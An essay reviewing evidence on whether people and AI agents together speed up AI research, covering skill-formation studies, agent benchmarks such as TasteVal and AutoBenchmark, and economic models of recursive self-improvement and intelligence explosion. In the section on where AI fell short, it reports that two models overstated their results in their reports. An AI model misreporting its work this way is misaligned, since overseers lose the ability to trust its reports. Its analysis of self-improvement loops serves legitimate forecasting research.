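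*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such ratings. It analyses 527 descriptions by scientists from many fields of a recent task they had done with AI. Just over half of the scientists said they had run the code to check it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked, but was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. The survey measured confidence, so it cannot show whose trust was justified.

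Employees quoted by Anthropic describe similar problems. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script, because these gave them some awareness of each other's work. A researcher surveyed for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) said that the English in papers was improving "but we don't know what we're writing anymore". These remarks show that some researchers feel they are losing track of their work, but they come from only a few people and do not establish how common the problem is or whether anyone's ability has declined.

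*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that such losses could compound. Researchers develop taste by doing tedious work, such as deriving a formula by hand. If agents do that work, new researchers will be worse at choosing problems and catching errors. The quality of research will then fall, and the field will depend more on agents to make up for it. This would be the reverse of co-improvement, since each round would leave people less capable. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no data to support it. It also assumes that researchers can't get the same training another way, yet the programmers who questioned the AI about its code learned a good deal.

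### What a proper study would measure

Companies' detailed logs of how their researchers use AI are a poor record of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data mostly capture people applying skills they already have. If an experienced researcher gives an agent excellent instructions, a reader of the log can't tell whether the researcher learned to do so from AI or from ten years of research without it.

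A better design would test researchers without AI, follow them through several months of normal work, and test them again. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) uses this sequence in a short experiment with logic puzzles, where people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. For AI researchers, the tests should cover skills they still need when agents write the code, such as finding a hidden fault in a training run, predicting the result of an experiment, or spotting an unsupported conclusion in an agent's report. Some tests should allow AI, because directing agents is also a skill and people may be getting better at it.

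The study would need a comparison group, since researchers gain experience with or without AI. Few would agree to work without it for months. In METR's second trial, developers withdrew or held back tasks. Even in Shen and Tamkin's roughly hour-long early pilots, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. It would be easier to let everyone use AI and randomise how it helps. One group's agent could only deliver results, while the other's could also ask for a prediction before each experiment and explain its main decisions afterwards. If the second group did better on the later tests, the study would show that the way people used AI caused the difference, which existing studies cannot establish.

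Testing whether researchers and AI produce better ideas together than separately requires a separate comparison. Researchers alone, AI alone and the two together would each propose experiments on the same problem, and judges who did not know the source of each proposal would choose which to run. Neither the Go study nor the chess study made this comparison. In the chess study, the grandmasters learned concepts that AlphaZero already had.

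## Do researchers and AI together do better than AI alone?

Weston and Foerster expect researchers working with AI to make faster progress than AI working alone. Most studies of AI assistance test whether people do better with AI than without it, which is an easier standard to meet. Someone whose AI partner is much better at a task can improve just by copying the AI, and the pair may still do worse than the AI would alone.

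Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, applied the stricter test to 106 experiments. They compared each combination with whichever of its members did better alone:

gain from combining = result together − the better of (person alone, AI alone)

In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%. Together they reached 90%, better than either alone. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%, worse than AI alone.

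On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, although they did better than people alone. They tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. One likely reason is that someone who is better at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

In most of these experiments, people made a decision after seeing an AI recommendation. People and AI together did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but few experiments covered creation tasks, and the average gain on them was too small to distinguish from zero. AI research involves both kinds of task. Much of the AI in these experiments was far weaker than a current research agent.

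Chess shows how a partnership can change as the AI improves. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs. The amateurs were good at running their programs and deciding which one to trust when the programs disagreed. For some years, teams like theirs could beat programs playing alone, but that advantage faded as the programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake.

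Unlike chess, where the rules define winning, AI research requires people to decide what the work should achieve. They may still be useful for that when they can no longer improve on the individual steps.

### Building benchmarks with and without direction

Li and colleagues tested how much human direction helps with this kind of open-ended work. AutoBenchmark, the system behind their test of silent training faults, used Muse Spark 1.1 as the research agent and gave it ten rounds to build and revise each benchmark. In each round, Muse Spark 1.1 and a weaker Meta model also attempted the benchmark's ten tasks, and a low score counted as success.

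Each new round started from the lowest-scoring version that had passed the quality checks. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but failed the feasibility check, so the agent went back to its third version. By the eighth round, it had a version that passed with a score of 43.5.

Before a run, the agent received no direction, one sentence saying what the benchmark should measure, or a detailed specification with a set of chosen sources. Without direction, it picked its own subject. With direction, it built one of two benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing ideas that researchers have already tried and abandoned. Two models whose results the agent never saw, Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, then attempted the best version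 from each run:

| Direction from people | Benchmark | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent's own choice | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Rebuttal Bench | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Rebuttal Bench | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Graveyard Bench | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Graveyard Bench | 52 | 84.4 |

The comparison with the unaided agent is weak. Li and colleagues ran the agent without direction only once, and it chose a different subject, which may explain part of the gap between 98.0 and 65.9. Comparing one sentence of direction with a detailed specification is fairer because the subject stays the same. With one sentence, Claude Opus 5 scored 17 points lower on Rebuttal Bench and 6 points lower on Graveyard Bench, though with only ten tasks the smaller difference could easily be chance. The specification also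 came with the sources, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

A better comparison comes from the silent-fault test, where the experimenters split the run into two branches. The agent seemed stuck by then, with Muse Spark 1.1 still scoring above 92. In one branch, a person then told the agent to set the solver a job lasting several hours, build each environment from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the code behaves. On the best version from that branch, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 64.2 and Nemotron scored 48.8. On the best version from the branch without guidance, they scored 88.1 and 83.8, respectively.

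The two branches shared the same agent, subject, sources and first five rounds, so the instructions probably caused the difference. They didn't tell the agent what to measure, only how to build it. But this was a single run, and the person stepped in when the agent had stalled, which is when help is most likely to matter.

In all these runs, Muse Spark 1.1 both built the benchmarks and judged their quality, so its passing verdicts may overstate how sound the tasks are. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. They used newer Meta models elsewhere in the paper, and a stronger agent might already need less help.

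### Where AI matched or beat researchers

Agents need less direction when a task comes with a reliable score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

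share of the gap closed = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is its accuracy after training with the method. If w is 60% and c is 80%, a method that brings s to 70% closes half the gap between w and c.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents closed 97% of the gap and cost about $18,000.

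The comparison favored the agents. They worked a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day would work 112 hours in a week. The agents could also devise their own methods, while the researchers tuned known ones, and the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not get a strong enough signal from the model, and that questioning it differently might work.

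People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and they could also help during the search. When each agent had a different research direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score than when the agents all chose their own. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches. But in early trials, prescribing the agents' steps often made the results worse, and agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

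Detailed instructions helped in AutoBenchmark, so the two projects' results seem to conflict on how closely people should direct an agent. This may be because an agent with a good way to score its results can find out for itself which steps work. AutoBenchmark's agent could measure how hard its tasks were, but had no comparable measure of whether they were worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with a stronger human standard. They wanted to measure judgement about experiments separately from programming skill, so the person or model taking the test only describes each experiment and interprets the result, and a fixed coding agent carries it out. There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best human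 attempt at each task as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

where both times are for reaching the same score. A model that needs 10 hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, measured as a fraction of the expert's improvement over a simple starting solution, have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

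Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal can show that a model beats an expert, but not whether it would beat an expert who worked with it. The transcripts suggest that an expert might help by checking whether improvements are larger than random variation. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this.

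The models also did worse without a score to work with. On versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so the models had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so the models would compare better under equal conditions.

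Anthropic studied judgement in its own research, where there is usually no score. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models saw each session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

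Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so Claude could make the better choice in most of them and still have worse judgement overall. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of Claude's. The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments.

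Even in this selection, Claude Mythos Preview's proposal failed to beat the researcher's choice 36% of the time. A researcher who could always recognise the better of the two would do better than either alone. But recognising the better option is hard without hindsight, and the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments suggest that people often fail.

### Where AI alone fell short

Agents have done much worse when they had to invent a method or decide whether an answer was good enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and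 still did not fully solve the task.

Other searches have also produced few new ideas. The company Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by 18 models to make a training program faster, and none led to a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of TasteVal's AI submissions against the research literature, and it found no newly invented components. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so a short task with a fixed score may be a poor test of inventiveness for both people and AI.

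*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. The projects used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if it were a conference submission. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

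The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

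Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults the experts later raised and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had more than half of their budget for model use left. A researcher who checked in after the first day could have told them to start again, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such advice would have rescued either project.

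Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, although this agent overspent early instead of leaving money unused.

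They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. The same limits may have lowered its result in Epoch AI's invention test. Stronger models have appeared since both studies. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff in November 2026, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

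### Execution, experiments and problems

Whether a researcher adds anything depends on the type of work. Execution means carrying out a task that someone has already specified, and AI increasingly does this alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

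The average hides large differences. The following figures combine OpenAI's estimates for specific tasks with its estimates for broader categories, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports:

| Work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
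| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

A researcher who helps with a task the agent would have finished anyway mostly adds delay. The agent usually needs a person's help with the tasks in the lower rows of the table. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct, so a researcher may have to check even the tasks agents handle best.

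The evidence on choosing experiments is more divided. When the problem is fixed and the score is trustworthy, the best model now uses computing time more efficiently than the best of a few experts. Experts may regain their advantage when there is no score, but Jaffe and Sherburn's four tasks are too few to be sure. Researchers in AI companies often lack a trustworthy score because they have to build their own imperfect measures of progress.

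People have the clearest advantage in choosing problems and finding approaches to them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding a field's general directions than its concrete approaches. Neither generating up to 17 times as many proposals nor giving the agents more information about the field closed the gap.

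An agent scores higher on this measure when it agrees with human researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would lower its score. Researchers could also agree with one another because they follow the same fashions. *IdeaTaste* is therefore stronger evidence that AI chooses differently from people than that it chooses worse.

Reports from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion without relying on that measure. Between January and August 2026, its researchers gave agents more work at every stage of research but still rarely had them do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models, the pretraining researchers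 credited people with all the core ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

Some pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. This is the most direct evidence of the joint ideas that Weston and Foerster hope for, though it rests on a few people's recollections, and nobody knows what the researchers or Codex would have found alone. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

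### What remains human

In the experiments where human guidance improved an agent's work, people gave that guidance at only a few points. They wrote a specification, chose sources, assigned different starting directions or stepped in when the work stalled. None of these experiments tested the closer collaboration that Weston and Foerster propose. Wen and colleagues' experience with prescribed steps suggests that more human involvement is not always better.

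The human share is shrinking quickly where anyone has measured it. OpenAI's estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though this may overstate the change in ability because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. TasteVal's compute multiplier doubles even faster, and the leading models went from well below the expert standard to above it within a year. There is no comparable series of measurements for choosing problems. The change between OpenAI's two models took two months but involved only a few ideas, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

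People may also matter less to progress than their control over the choice of problems suggests. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. AI is already good at much of that incremental work. But someone still has to decide which failures matter and which results to trust, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents made such decisions badly. If rivals are moving faster, companies may also stop waiting for researchers' judgement, even though AI can't yet replace it.

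When people remain involved, their expertise appears to make a difference, at least up to a point. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

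A model rated how well each user understood the task, and Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value. It counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

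Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other occupations. Experts also got more work out of each instruction, with a typical message setting off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice.

A model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated some users as more expert just because their sessions went smoothly. If the pattern is real, most of the benefit comes from a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery adds only a little more. That may not hold for AI research, where the hard decisions are less routine than in most of these sessions. AI researchers directed AutoBenchmark's agent, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a less experienced person's instructions would have helped as much.

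## When the gains compound

Gains compound only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. AI can speed up research without this happening. For example, a company whose staff become three times as productive may keep working at that new pace from one model to the next, without accelerating further. Whether gains compound depends on how much of the research AI does, how much extra effort helps, and how quickly the easy improvements run out.

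### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change to a company's code takes nine hours to write and test, and a colleague then takes an hour to review it. If AI makes the writing and testing ten times as fast, they take 54 minutes. The review still takes an hour, so the whole job drops from ten hours to 1 hour 54 minutes, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI wrote and tested the code instantly, the job would be only ten times as fast, because the review would still take an hour.

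Review now takes 53% of the job's time, up from 10%, so speeding it up has become more valuable. Halving the review time would make the job 7.1 times as fast as it was originally, compared with 6.9 times if the remaining coding time were halved instead.

Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude is useful as an extra reviewer. But the test did not measure how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch, and a company would need to know that before it removed human review.

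Under Amdahl's law, the maximum overall speedup depends only on the share of the work that stays slow. It is 10 times if people do 10% of the work, 20 times if they do 5%, and 100 times if they do 1%. A better model can therefore raise the maximum by taking over more of people's work, but not by doing its existing share faster.

### A model of the loop

Amdahl's law describes a single increase in speed. To follow the loop through many rounds, economists use a model of how ideas accumulate that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form,

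growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

Here A is AI capability, which economists often measure as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. R is research effort. The growth rate is relative to the current level of A, like an interest rate, and the formula omits a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises with more effort. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%.

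The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as capability grows. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then have to look for another improvement. If β is 0.4, each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate by 24% unless effort increases.

With a fixed amount of effort, growth slows down. But if AI does all the research, effort increases with capability. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

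growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and stays at a constant rate if the ratio is 1. If it is below 1, capability still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion lacks the condition that λ/β be greater than 1.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last. This happens when the amount of work researchers can do grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

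### Adding people

In co-improvement, people supply part of the effort. A simple way to represent this is

R = H^(1−θ) × A^θ

H is human ability, including the number of researchers. θ is the weight of AI in research, from 0 if people do everything to 1 if AI does everything. If human ability stays constant, only the A^θ part grows, and the condition for compounding becomes

θλ/β > 1

Weston and Foerster also want researchers to become more capable as AI improves. Suppose human ability rises as A^η, where η measures how strongly ability responds to better AI. Research effort then rises as A^(θ + (1 − θ)η), and this exponent replaces θ in the condition.

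The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. They use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so λ/β is 1.5:

| Who does the research | Condition | Growth rate after capability doubles five times |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | Twice as high |
| People and AI, θ = 0.5, human ability constant (η = 0) | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 29% lower |
| People and AI, θ = 0.5, human ability rising (η = 0.4) | 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 | 7% higher |

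The gains compound in the third row but not in the second, and they do so only because the researchers improve too. An η of 0.4 means that human ability rises by 32% each time AI capability doubles. With these numbers, any η above one third would make the gains compound. But the acceleration in the third row is so weak that capability would have to double 50 times before the growth rate doubled.

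Nobody has measured η for AI researchers. The studies of Go players and programmers suggest it could be positive or negative, depending on how people use AI. For the gains to compound, η would also have to stay positive for many rounds, but people may reach a limit to what they can learn. H counts what researchers contribute themselves, so output that disappears when they lose access to AI belongs in the AI term.

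The formula can also be used to compare co-improvement with automation. If AI took over enough work to raise θ from 0.5 to 0.7, growth would increase as much as if η rose from 0 to 0.4 with θ still at 0.5. Better researchers would speed up progress less as AI did more of the research. An η of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the exponent at θ = 0.5 but only 0.04 at θ = 0.9, so the case for co-improvement as the faster route weakens as AI takes over.

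### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate λ/β from historical growth rates. If capability has grown at a steady rate while effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case,

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, the ratio is 1. If efficiency quadruples, the ratio is 2.

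*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) built on that work with a more detailed model. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, adds a new estimate based mainly on the cost of running language models.

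The last column gives the weight that AI would need in research for the gains to compound, if human ability stayed constant and the central estimate were right:

| Estimate | Field | λ/β | Range | θ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Impossible |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
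| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which suggests that the gains could compound if AI did nearly all the research, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The estimates are not fully independent, because Eth and Davidson drew heavily on the same earlier work as Davidson and Houlden.

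All these figures come from periods when research effort grew gradually. If automation increased effort a thousandfold within months, the return could be much lower, because so many researchers would have trouble dividing up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to do research in parallel may matter much more in that situation than it did in the past.

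### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The historical estimates leave out how much current AI contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues add this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first quantity is λ/β, and the other two together correspond to θ. If the product is above 1, better algorithms raise research effort enough to speed up the search for still better ones.

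Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third quantity at about 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the gains to compound.

One analysis estimates how much each point has added by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and uses the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers later reported. Over 16 points, a fourfold uplift averages 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required an uplift of more than ninefold.

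This calculation is rough. The fourfold figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and is probably too high, and research effort rises less than staff productivity does. The result depends just as much on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year if all stages of development are included. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1.

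The next table repeats the calculation with both rates of algorithmic progress, and with Kwa's estimate of uplift as well as the one from Anthropic's staff. The gains compound if the result is above 1:

| Uplift for researchers | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 times (median answer at Anthropic) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

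The result is above 1 only when both higher assumptions are used. But all four figures are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, above the 15% threshold. So the calculation is better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the loop today.

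Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, identify the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They list many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

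An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI can make it at most twice as fast, however quickly it finds the improvements. Gains are also limited if AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If each uses half of the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress has to come from the other.

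AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because algorithms are easier to test than many other kinds of work.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

Better AI gives a company more research labour, but not immediately more chips. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips. If they can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, a shortage of chips matters less.

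Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what has to be true for explosive growth once AI can replace human researchers completely and the supply of chips stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
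|---|---|
| σ above 1: labour can replace computing power | λ/β > 1 |
| σ equal to 1: labour can partly replace it | (labour's weight) × λ/β > 1 |
| σ below 1: a shortage of computing power eventually stops the gains | Ideas must become easier to find as AI improves |

The middle case has the same form as the condition for people and AI, with computing power as the input that doesn't grow. If labour's weight is 0.5 and λ/β is 1.5, their product is again 0.75 and the gains do not compound, even though AI does all the researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion without AI.

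To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, the price of computing fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs would appear to be good substitutes. Their estimate, based on 27 observations that each covered one company in one year, was 2.58.

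A second estimate counts near-frontier experiments instead of total computing power. Each of these experiments needs more computing power as frontier models grow, so the number that can be run may be what matters to a researcher. The price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. With this measure, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

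The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate records of research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. Later work casts doubt on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

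Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal offers some evidence that better judgement can replace computing power, but it did not cover experiments near the size of a frontier model. This matters because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales and may need larger training runs to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

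A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but recognise that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

In practice the supply of chips can grow, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that companies spend on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and expect it to be slower than the one in which AI helps improve algorithms. The investment loop could sustain or even accelerate progress when better algorithms alone would not.

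### Work that only people can do

Amdahl's law also applies to whole economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones founded much of the literature on AI and economic growth with a 2017 paper. In their model, production requires many tasks, and AI automates some of them. If the remaining tasks are essential, they take up a growing share of costs and hold back growth, however productive the automated tasks become. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and because of it the three emphasise that explosive growth requires full automation.

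Tadepalli applies their model to AI research. The simpler growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under this simpler model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The simpler model also implies that many copies of a mediocre AI model could replace a much better one.

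Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. The gains compound only if both improve fast enough.

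For the gains to compound, the share of work that only people can do has to keep shrinking, which raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup. Automation never has to be complete, whereas in Aghion, Jones and Jones's account it does.

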